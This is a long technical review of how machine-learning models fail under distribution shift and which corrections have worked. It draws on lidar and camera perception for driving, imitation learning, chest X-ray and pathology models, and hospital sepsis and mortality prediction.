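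Freezing the network had a larger effect when the training images came from GTA5. The scores on Cityscapes were 65.7 with everything trained, 68.1 with the network frozen and 70.7 with the small insertions. This improvement requires no data from the deployment distribution, so the team can make the change before knowing where the car will drive.

The remaining errors are more common in some conditions than in others. Without ACDC images, Wei and colleagues' model scored 79.5 in snow, 78.2 in rain and 76.4 in fog, but only 70.6 at night. A model that copes with snow may also do very badly with some sensor faults. When the researchers added one common kind of severe random noise to Cityscapes images, their model's score fell to 6.2, while an older method scored 27.2.

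Night images also require different augmentation. Hoyer and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of daytime images during training, but not when adapting to datasets that included night scenes. Night images are so dark and low in contrast that further changes can destroy their content.

### Why German cars confused the laser detector

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, which a detector uses to draw a box around each vehicle. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested how well such detectors work on data from places other than where they were trained. Its datasets include KITTI, collected around Karlsruhe, Germany, and one from the company Waymo, collected in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View.

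The metric was average precision, which combines the share of cars that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A detection counted as correct only if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes was more than 70% of their combined volume. On moderately difficult cars in the Waymo data, a detector trained on Waymo scored 67.9, while one trained on KITTI scored 12.3.

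Differences in car size were the main cause of the detection failures, although the sensors, streets and weather also differed. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about five metres long, and in Germany it was a four-metre Volkswagen Golf. Suppose a detector trained on small cars finds a large one but draws a box that fits inside the true one. Its length is 20% too small, and its width and height are each 10% too small. The overlap is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, which is too low to count as a correct detection.

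Wang and colleagues confirmed this in two ways. First, they counted boxes as correct even if they matched the true boxes less closely. Detectors trained on other datasets then did about as well on KITTI as the one trained on it, so they had been finding the cars but misjudging their boxes. Second, they replaced the size of each predicted box with the true size, leaving its direction and the centre of its base unchanged. This raised the KITTI detector's score on Waymo data from 12.3 to 63.0, closing 91% of the gap. The size difference was probably real rather than a result of labelling habits, because most of the labelled boxes fitted tightly around the laser points.

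Their correction needs only the average length, width and height of cars in each place:

1. Subtract the average car size in training from the average in deployment.
2. Add the difference to every labelled box in the training data.
3. Stretch or shrink the laser points inside each box to fit, and put them back into the scene.
4. Fine-tune the detector on the altered scenes.

They compared this with adding the size difference to the predictions of an unchanged detector, and with fine-tuning the detector on ten labelled scenes from the new place.

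| Correction | KITTI to Waymo | Share of the gap closed | Waymo to KITTI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | | 13.2 | |
| Add the size difference to the predictions | 13.1 | 1% | 3.7 | −17% |
| Resize the cars in the training data | 49.4 | 67% | 47.1 | 61% |
| Fine-tune on ten local scenes | 55.3 | 77% | 51.8 | 69% |
| Train on data from the new place | 67.9 | | 68.9 | |

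Changing the predictions failed because the detector already makes slightly larger boxes for larger cars, so adding the full difference can overshoot. The right adjustment probably varies from car to car. When the laser hits the side of a car, the points show its length. When it hits only the back, the detector has to estimate the length from the cars it was trained on. Resizing the training data changes those estimates, and the detector can still use the points where they are informative.

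The problem resembles label shift. The frequency of each car size changes from place to place, but a car of a given size reflects the laser in much the same way everywhere. Methods that only make the inputs look alike, such as by changing the style of images, would not correct a model's bias toward the car sizes in its training data.

The correction worked less well for distant cars. It closed 45% of the gap between KITTI and Waymo for cars 50 to 70 metres away, compared with 63% for those within 30 metres. It also can't make up for a poor sensor. The nuScenes data, collected in Boston and Singapore, came from a 32-beam lidar, while KITTI's came from a 64-beam one. Even a detector trained and tested on nuScenes scored only 38.1 on the easiest cars, compared with 85.3 for one trained and tested on Waymo.

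Two features of the study make the results look more dramatic than they might be on the road. The strict overlap rule counts a car with a badly sized box as missed, though a planner could still brake for it. In the main experiments, the researchers took the average car sizes from the labels of the new dataset. A company would have to use registration or sales figures, which might match the local traffic less well.

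### How a policy drives itself into unfamiliar situations

A learned driving policy maps what the car perceives to steering and speed, so it partly determines its own future inputs. The simplest way to train one is to record a skilled driver and fit a model that imitates the driver's actions. The recordings mostly show a car in the middle of its lane. If the policy steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the edge, the policy receives inputs that the recordings hardly cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake and the car drifts further.

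Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2011. Suppose a journey consists of T decisions, and in situations that the expert would reach, the policy chooses wrongly with probability ε. Each decision costs 0 if the car is driving well and 1 if it isn't. In the worst case, a mistake at step t takes the car somewhere it has never seen, and it drives badly for the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all the steps at which the first mistake might happen gives an expected cost of roughly

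ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ½T²ε.

In general, the car's cost can exceed the expert's by at most T²ε. For a journey of T = 1,000 steps with a mistake probability of ε = 0.0001 per step, this bound is 100. Such a journey has about a 90% chance of containing no mistakes, so nearly all of the excess cost comes from the few journeys on which the car makes a mistake and doesn't recover.

More recordings of good driving may not help, because they contain few examples of recovery, and importance weighting can't supply the missing ones. The remedy proposed by Ross and his colleagues is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

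1. Train a policy on the expert's driving.
2. Let the policy drive and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat.

If the policy now errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, it makes Tε mistakes on average. The added cost is therefore about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. The full bound has further terms that shrink with more rounds of training. If the expert can recover almost at once, u is about 1, and the added cost in the example falls from 100 to 0.1.

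That thousandfold improvement depends on u being small. If one steering error puts the car in a ditch, even an expert can't recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε. The comparison also assumes the same ε in both cases. Unusual situations may be harder to learn, and the expert has to label enough of them to bring the error rate down.

Ross and his colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game. More laps of expert driving did not improve the imitating policy, but after 15 rounds of DAgger it stopped falling off the track. Although falling off is harmless in a game, developers can't let a weak policy make mistakes on a public road so that someone can label them. They can let it make mistakes in simulation, which introduces a mismatch between the simulator and the street, or put a safety driver in the car to take over. The safety driver's corrections show how to recover, but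 only from situations where the driver could still step in.

### Entering new cities

Developers of driverless taxis combine local data with restricted operation. In January 2025 Waymo announced that it would take its cars to ten new cities that year, starting with Las Vegas and San Diego, with trained people at the wheel. It limits the operational design domain of its driverless taxis by carrying passengers only within defined service areas. These facts come from the company, and they don't show how much the local driving improved its software. Measuring that improvement would require error rates from the same city before and after the software was updated.

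A driving system can fail when it meets a situation its designers left out. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An independent investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

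Adapting the cameras to night images would not have fixed that design fault. The car needed labelled examples of people crossing in unexpected places, and a tracker that kept an object's history when its class changed. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the Board named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

A detector for unfamiliar objects might not have been enough either. Such a detector compares the features a network computes for an object with those it computes for known objects, and the National Academies explain that networks learn only the features their training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from known ones in a way that never varied in training, the network may represent it as familiar.

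### What the road-vehicle standards ask about data

Traditional safety standards for cars deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm when nothing has broken but the design can't handle a situation. Manufacturers who follow it identify the conditions that could trigger such harm, test the known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones, until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a learned component, low sun or an unusual vehicle could be a triggering condition, whether or not the training data includes it.

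ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under this specification, the manufacturer sets safety requirements for the training data, collects and labels data to meet them, checks the result, analyses how gaps or errors could cause harm, and maintains the dataset after release. The specification does not prescribe a particular way to correct mismatched data.

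Data needs this scrutiny because it is effectively the specification of a learned component, as the National Academies point out. That specification is never complete, and it can also be wrong, as when someone labeling images for a detector draws a box badly or leaves one out.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which supports each claim about the system with evidence and reasoning. A manufacturer taking a German lidar detector to the United States would need results from American traffic, broken down by vehicle size and distance, because the detector's score on German roads would not support claims about its performance there. For a driving policy, the evidence would also have to include situations that the policy reaches through its own mistakes.

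## What has worked in medical imaging?

An X-ray contains traces of the hospital that took it, such as the characteristics of its scanner and the markers its technicians use. If a disease is more common at some hospitals than at others, a model can use these traces to predict the disease without learning what it looks like.

### How a pneumonia model recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a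 higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | New patients from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

The models trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other. They also did worse in Indiana, but that could be due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

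The score of 0.931 is misleading. When Zech and colleagues tested the same model on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the two hospitals' pneumonia cases but only 20% of their other X-rays. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined test.

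Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

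Training a model for a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

In another experiment, Zech and colleagues selected 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the two, keeping the overall prevalence at 5%. When prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Balancing prevalence across the training hospitals therefore seems to reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut,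 but the Indiana scores are too uncertain to show how much this helps at a new hospital.

Balancing also means discarding images. The model trained on all the available NIH and Mount Sinai data scored 0.815 in Indiana despite the imbalance, higher than any model trained on the smaller samples. A team should compare balancing with using more data.

Some shortcuts work at every hospital, so testing a model at another hospital can't reveal them. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, because doctors insert one to treat the condition. Zech and colleagues warn that a model might learn to detect the tube and then miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

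### Five causes of mismatch

The hospitals in this study differed in their equipment, their patients and the way they labelled images. Each cause of mismatch needs a different correction, and the evidence is much stronger for some corrections than for others.

| Cause | What changes | Most suitable correction | Evidence in imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue staining | The colours of the same tissue | Stain augmentation | Strong, from tests across laboratories |
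| Scanner or its software | How the same patient looks in an image | Aligning the model's scores, if the patients are unchanged | Promising, but from few studies |
| Disease prevalence | The share of patients who are sick | Adjusting probabilities and thresholds | Good, mostly from simulated shifts |
| Patient mix | Age, severity and stage of disease | Local labels, then recalibration or fine-tuning | Weak |
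| Labelling habits | Which patients count as sick | A common definition and new labels | Mostly reasoning |

### Staining: change the training images or the new ones?

Two common methods deal with differences in staining between laboratories. Stain normalisation converts all images, including those the model receives in use, to the colours of a chosen template. Stain augmentation, which includes the stain colour jitter described earlier, varies the colours of the training images only.

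In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on four tasks: finding dividing cells in breast tissue, finding tumours in lymph nodes, finding surface cells in the prostate, and sorting bowel tissue into nine types. They trained 760 networks on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested them on nine sets of images with different staining, mostly from other laboratories.

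The table gives the average AUC over the nine test sets, calculated from their results. All the networks also trained on images with random changes in shape, brightness and contrast.

| Normalisation | No colour augmentation | Light stain augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.716 | 0.949 |
| Separating the dyes mathematically | 0.872 | 0.915 |
| Matching colours using a lookup table | 0.911 | 0.933 |
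| Transferring the laboratory's style with a network | 0.856 | 0.947 |
| Training a network to undo colour changes | 0.933 | 0.946 |
| Converting to greyscale | 0.939 | Not tested |

Normalisation helped when there was no colour augmentation, but even the best normalisation method did slightly worse than converting the images to greyscale. With stain augmentation, normalisation brought no further improvement on average. Normalisation and augmentation both reduce the model's dependence on colour, so combining them is largely redundant. Augmentation also adds no processing after training, whereas normalising one large slide took between 22 minutes and more than three and a half hours, depending on the method.

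Normalisation could also lower performance. One test set contained prostate slides from the training hospital that had been stained and scanned differently. The network trained with stain augmentation scored 0.957 on them without normalisation, but only 0.816 when they were normalised by separating the dyes mathematically. Tellez and colleagues suggest that the older normalisation methods can hide useful features. By contrast, augmentation lowered performance on images like the training set by less than 1% on average.

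The study is also relevant to the conflicting results for colour changes on Camelyon17. Strong random changes in hue and saturation, which aren't specific to the dyes, gave an average AUC of 0.947, almost the same as light changes to the dyes themselves. General colour changes therefore don't always harm performance on tissue images, though light changes in hue and saturation did worse, at 0.933.

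*Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compared stain augmentation with algorithms designed to learn from several environments. Its benchmark used small images from MIDOG22, a dataset for detecting dividing cells, and held out each of five environments in turn. Over 1,260 training runs, standard training with stain augmentation performed best. The next best algorithms, RSC and EQRM, had F1 scores (which combine the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct) of 75.7% and 75.2%. Small margins on one dataset don't establish a firm ranking, but the result gives a team little reason to start with a more complicated algorithm.

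### Do pathology foundation models still recognise the hospital?

Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on many tissue images, often millions. A team can keep such a network fixed and train a small classifier on its features. Because the pretraining images come from many laboratories, these features might depend less on staining and scanners.

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten publicly available models on 2,000 small images from five medical centres, covering cancers of five organs. Simple classifiers identified the medical centre from the models' features with 93–99% accuracy. Using features from one model, Phikon-v2, they identified the centre with 99% accuracy but the type of cancer with only 83%.

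They also measured which images a model treats as similar. For each image, they found the 50 others with the closest features, and then calculated a robustness index over the whole dataset:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same medical centre).

If 30 of an image's 50 neighbours have the same cancer type and 40 come from the same centre, its ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Newer models were not always better, as Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 and the original Phikon scored 0.84.

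De Jong and colleagues tested whether the encoded hospital information affects classification. They examined the errors of a classifier that gives each image the most common label among its neighbours, using breast and bowel images from all five hospitals. If the hospital had no influence, about one in five of the neighbours that led to these errors would have come from the same hospital as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did. The classifier was mistaking one organ for another because the images came from the same hospital.

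These tests used the same hospitals for training and testing, so they don't measure how much accuracy falls at a new one. A 2026 benchmark, *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, measured this for ten models. On images from new hospitals and scanners, the models remained highly accurate at classifying whole slides as tumour or normal, but they clearly lost accuracy at classifying small patches into several tissue types. Mixing images from all sources in both the training and test data hid this loss.

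The difference between the tasks makes sense because a slide contains many patches, and mistakes on a few may not change the overall result. A foundation model that works for one diagnosis at a new hospital may therefore fail for another.

The most extensive test of whether pathology models pick up traces of the hospital an image came from is PathoROB, a benchmark covering 34 medical centres. According to a June 2026 account by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped to develop it, classifiers could identify the hospital from the features of 20 foundation models with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. Larger models trained on more varied data did better, but all 20 had some weakness. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*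 (2026) found that a measure of the robustness of a model's features correlated closely with how much the classifiers built on them relied on shortcuts.

Changing the features after pretraining can reduce the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the PathoROB researchers combined stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the features, but some loss of accuracy between hospitals remained. Fine-tuning the foundation model itself looks more promising. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses contrastive training, which pulls the features of matching images together and pushes those of other images apart. This raised every tested model's score on PathoROB's version of the robustness index by 0.048 to 0.366, to around 0.9. The features' separation of biological classes changed comparatively little.

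Training a small set of additional parameters in a foundation model may also help. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) did this with strong augmentation in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features. They say only that the features "may" be more robust across hospitals.

De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove every trace of the hospital without side effects. Hospitals treat different patients, so features that identify a hospital probably correlate with medically relevant ones, such as cancer risk. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, making its images indistinguishable from another's could remove information about the cancer. A team therefore needs to check diagnostic accuracy at a hospital it has not used for training, as well as improving the index.

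Public benchmarks may also make foundation models look better than they are. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*, a review, notes that many of these models are pretrained on the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, and then tested on images from it. The test images may therefore come from the same hospitals as the training images, or even from the same slides.

### Prevalence: keep the ranking but change the threshold

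A change in prevalence can make a model's results much less useful even if it ranks patients as well as before. For each test, Zech and colleagues chose the threshold at which the model would catch 95% of pneumonia cases. When the model trained at Mount Sinai was tested there, 48% of the patients it flagged had pneumonia, compared with 1.4% at the NIH. The NIH figure would still have been about 2% if the model had been equally good at excluding patients without pneumonia in both places, so most of the fall came from the difference in prevalence.

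When prevalence falls from 34.2% to 1.2%, the odds correction for label shift divides every patient's odds by about 43, so a patient rated at 50% should be rated at about 2%. Suppose a clinic wants a doctor to review anyone with at least a 10% chance of pneumonia. It can select the same patients either by correcting the probabilities and using a threshold of 10%, or by leaving the scores alone and using a threshold of about 83%.

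Godau and colleagues tested prevalence corrections on 30 medical image classification tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). As the prevalence in deployment moved further from that in development, the models' probabilities became less accurate and their thresholds moved further from the best choice. The researchers estimated the new prevalence and used it to adjust the model's outputs and threshold, without labelled images from the new hospital. This improved decisions and made performance estimates more reliable. However, they created the shifts by changing the class frequencies in existing datasets, so the images within each class stayed the same, as the correction assumes.

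The assumption that only prevalence differs may not hold in real hospitals. When the Mount Sinai model was tested at the NIH, its AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717. Multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor can't reverse that fall, because it doesn't change how the patients are ranked. A fall in AUC is a sign that something besides prevalence has changed, such as the scanner, the severity of the disease or the labels.

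### Scanner changes: align the scores, if the patients are the same

New equipment can alter a model's scores even if the patients are the same, and so can a software update, according to Butler and colleagues. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a correction in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023) and tested it on breast cancer screening and tissue images. Their method, unsupervised prediction alignment, adjusts the new scores so that their distribution matches the one from before the change. It needs images from the new scanner but not their diagnoses.

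Suppose a screening programme recalls every woman with a score above 0.80, and that 4% of women exceeded this score with the old scanner but 10% do with the new one. If 4% of women now score above 0.90, alignment converts 0.90 to 0.80. It likewise converts every other new score to the old score that the same share of women exceeded. The programme can keep its threshold, and the recall rate returns to 4%. Like the prevalence correction, alignment keeps patients in the same order, so it helps when the new scanner raises or lowers scores consistently but not when tumours fail to show up in its images.

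The method assumes that the patient mix, including the prevalence of cancer, has not changed. Suppose the programme also begins to examine women whose doctors have found a lump, so that 100 of every 1,000 women examined now have cancer. With alignment, the programme would still recall only 40 of every 1,000, so it would miss at least 60 of the 100 women with cancer even if the model ranked everyone perfectly.

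Prevalence correction and alignment make opposite assumptions, so when the model flags more patients, prevalence correction raises everyone's score while alignment lowers it. Applying the wrong one can make a manageable problem serious, so Roschewitz and colleagues later developed a way to identify the type of shift first. Their method uses the model's predictions and general image features to tell whether the prevalence, the images or both have changed. They tested it on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images.

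The features help because a change in prevalence should alter only the proportions of sick and healthy patients. If giving more weight to the old images of sick patients reproduces the new distribution, a change in prevalence is enough to explain it. If a difference remains, the equipment or the patients have probably changed as well. Unlabelled images aren't always enough to identify the cause, as the earlier clinic example showed, so confirming the diagnoses of a small sample of patients is still the safest check.

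### Patient mix and labelling habits

Differences in patient mix are harder to correct because they can change many things at once. Hospital patients are typically sicker than family doctors' patients, and Butler and colleagues warn that a model developed in a hospital may give inaccurate probabilities in primary care. Adjusting for prevalence is not enough if the disease is also at an earlier stage and looks different. A team then needs labelled local images, first to check whether the model still ranks patients well. If it does, recalibration may be enough. Otherwise, the model needs fine-tuning or more varied training data.

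A model's performance can also decline within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a model to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original test data but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, whose collection continued for another 11 months. The drop alone isn't enough to determine what caused it: the patients, the disease or the way the data was originally split.

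Labels can differ even when the patients and images do not. At Mount Sinai, a program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than at the other two sources. Zech and colleagues believe this may have contributed to the hospital's high prevalence of pneumonia. Correcting for prevalence would then treat a difference in labeling as a difference in disease. Recalibrating on local labels would fit the model to local labeling practices, which is an improvement only if those practices are sound. The better remedy is to agree on a definition and relabel a sample from each hospital.

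Doctors can also leave marks that reveal their judgement. Butler and colleagues discuss models that detect skin cancer from photographs on which dermatologists have circled suspicious areas. A model can learn to treat the ink as evidence of cancer, and then fail at a clinic where doctors mark fewer spots or mark them differently. Because the developers know what the shortcut is, they can edit the ink out of the training photographs or train on photographs from clinics with different marking habits. Neither approach requires data from the new clinic, but the model must still be able to recognise cancer from the skin alone.

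A correction that helps on average can make results worse for some patients, as happened with the normalised prostate slides. Tellez and colleagues found this harm because they reported results by laboratory, but they did not report them by patients' age, sex or ethnicity. A hospital that adopts a correction should compare results before and after it for each of these groups, particularly those that were rare in the training data.

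### Few studies follow new patients

Almost all of this evidence is retrospective, meaning that researchers tested their models on archived images. In a prospective study, they choose the patients and the method of analysis before collecting the images. This makes it harder to select convenient cases or to adjust a correction after seeing the results. If doctors use the model during the study, the study can also show whether their decisions improve.

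Pathology foundation models still have little evidence of this kind. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*, a review, finds that they rely mainly on retrospective data and that evidence of clinical benefit is limited. One of the larger evaluations, *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026), tested a model on 45 groups of patients from nine hospitals. Only two of the groups were prospective, and their 525 patients all came from one hospital, so the prospective results can't show how the model's accuracy varies between hospitals.

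## What has worked in predictions from patient records?

Hospitals use electronic patient records to predict who will develop an infection, need a ventilator or die. A record holds only what staff decided to measure and write down, so it reflects their habits as well as the patient's health. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) calls the pattern of visits, tests and gaps in a record "clinical presence". A missing test is informative because it often means a doctor saw no reason to order one.

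### Why the same entry can mean different things

Suppose 30 of every 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis. One hospital orders a blood test for lactate only for the 150 patients its doctors suspect have sepsis, including all 30 who do, so 20% of those tested have it. Another hospital tests everyone, so 3% of those tested have it. A model trained at the first hospital learns to treat having the test at all as a strong sign of sepsis, so it overestimates everyone's risk at the second. Sepsis is equally common at both hospitals and affects the body in the same way, but the difference in testing changes both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y), so neither importance weighting nor the label-shift correction fits this case.

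The meaning of recorded values and outcomes can change too. Butler and colleagues point out that two clinicians may score the same patient's level of consciousness differently, and that some clinics measure body mass index while others rely on what patients report. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. In 2016 the criteria for sepsis changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so a model trained on the older labels predicts a different condition from the one doctors now diagnose.

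### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US medical records software company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a regression model with the same coefficients at every hospital. Epic developed the model on data from 2013 to 2015. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* reports that when Andrew Wong and his colleagues tested it on Michigan Medicine patients from 2018 and 2019, it did worse than expected and produced many false alerts.

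*Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a 2021 evaluation of a sepsis prediction model that covered 27,697 people and found an AUC of 0.63. Across external evaluations, AUCs ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 (good), according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists three likely reasons for the poor results: the model used antibiotics as a predictor, its developers had checked it against labels not based on clinical criteria, and it generalised poorly. The first is a case of clinical presence, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The model was therefore partly predicting what the doctor had concluded,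 and its accuracy depended on local prescribing habits.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees, used the newer definition of sepsis, and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Their study was prospective, unlike most of the imaging evidence. They set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

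| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that begin in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The original version of Epic's sepsis model had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7–14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The new version did better on every measure at every site. Local tuning's share of the improvement is unknown because Epic also changed the type of model and the labels, and all four sites tuned the model before using it.

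The new version's alerts may also have affected its measured accuracy. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to count as a correct prediction. The old version ran silently during the study, so this effect would favour the new one. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

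Local tuning did not make the scores comparable between hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The model did better at sites where more sepsis began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. Laboratory speed also mattered, because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the model had a usable score.

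False alarms are still common, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Seven methods across American regions

Training a model on data from several hospitals at once might teach it to ignore local habits that would mislead it. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) tested this on eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from over 200 US hospitals. The task was to predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether a patient would die in hospital, as 11.5% of the 30,680 patients did.

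Zhang and colleagues trained models on data from hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested them on the South, comparing standard training with seven domain generalisation methods, including IRM and CORAL. Standard training had an AUC of 0.879, and the other methods had between 0.856 and 0.876. A model trained only on the South scored 0.852, so training on the other regions had not lowered performance there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the South was probably not a different distribution for this task, and that the result is not a fair test of the methods. But forcing the models harder to ignore regional differences lowered performance in the South, which shows that a correction can do harm when there is no mismatch to correct.

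The study included one real mismatch, in chest X-rays. Standard training on two American collections scored 0.862 on a collection from outside the United States, compared with 0.894 for a model trained on data from there. All seven alternatives did worse than standard training at identifying eight conditions. On pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and standard training 0.718, though the scores for standard training varied by about 0.05 between runs.

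Zhang and colleagues created a mismatch in the intensive-care data by adding a misleading yes-or-no entry to the patient records. The entry matched the outcome for 80–100% of patients in the training regions but only 10% in the South. A model trained the standard way relied on the entry and scored 0.305, far worse than guessing. The best alternative method scored 0.400. A model that ignored the entry would have scored about 0.88, so the best method recovered only a sixth of the loss. When the entry matched 60–80% of outcomes in training, the best method improved on standard training by 0.03.

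The choice of settings affected the scores much more than the choice of method. For the scores above, the researchers chose each model's settings using patients from the training regions. When they instead used a separate group of patients, for whom the clue was right half the time, the score for standard training rose from 0.305 to 0.678, and IRM became the best method at 0.733. As in DomainBed, the gain depended on labelled data from outside the training environments.

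In another experiment, the researchers removed patients so that the death rates in the training regions were 60–80% for men and 5–15% for women, while those in the South were 10% for men and 50% for women. Standard training scored 0.766 without the patient's sex as an input and 0.652 with it. The best alternatives scored 0.782 and 0.657, but these differences were well within the variation between runs. No method was both more accurate than standard training and fairer to men and women.

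Zhang and colleagues suggest that these methods do better on artificial clues than on real data because an artificial clue is a single strong signal, while real misleading correlations are subtle and numerous. Also, a method can detect that a relation is unstable only if the relation varies among the training hospitals. When they made the training regions differ more in another false signal, standard training improved from 0.388 to 0.556 without any change to the method.

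*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) reports more favourable results in a later comparison on eICU, where the task was to predict readmission at hospitals not used in training. The uncorrected model had an AUC of 0.513, and a model with access to the new hospitals had an AUC of 0.693. IRM closed 39% of that gap, and the paper's own method, UdonCare, closed 60%. These methods may therefore help when the gap is large. However, the evidence comes from UdonCare's developers, and their uncorrected model did barely better than guessing, which left unusual room for improvement.

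### One hospital over twelve years

Conditions at a single hospital can also change over time, as its patients, equipment and practices do. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, using MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. They divided intensive-care patients into four periods between 2008 and 2019. Four hours after admission, their models predicted death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, the start of invasive ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week.

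When a model was trained on data from 2008–2010 and never updated, its AUC fell most for sepsis prediction, dropping 0.090 by 2017–2019.

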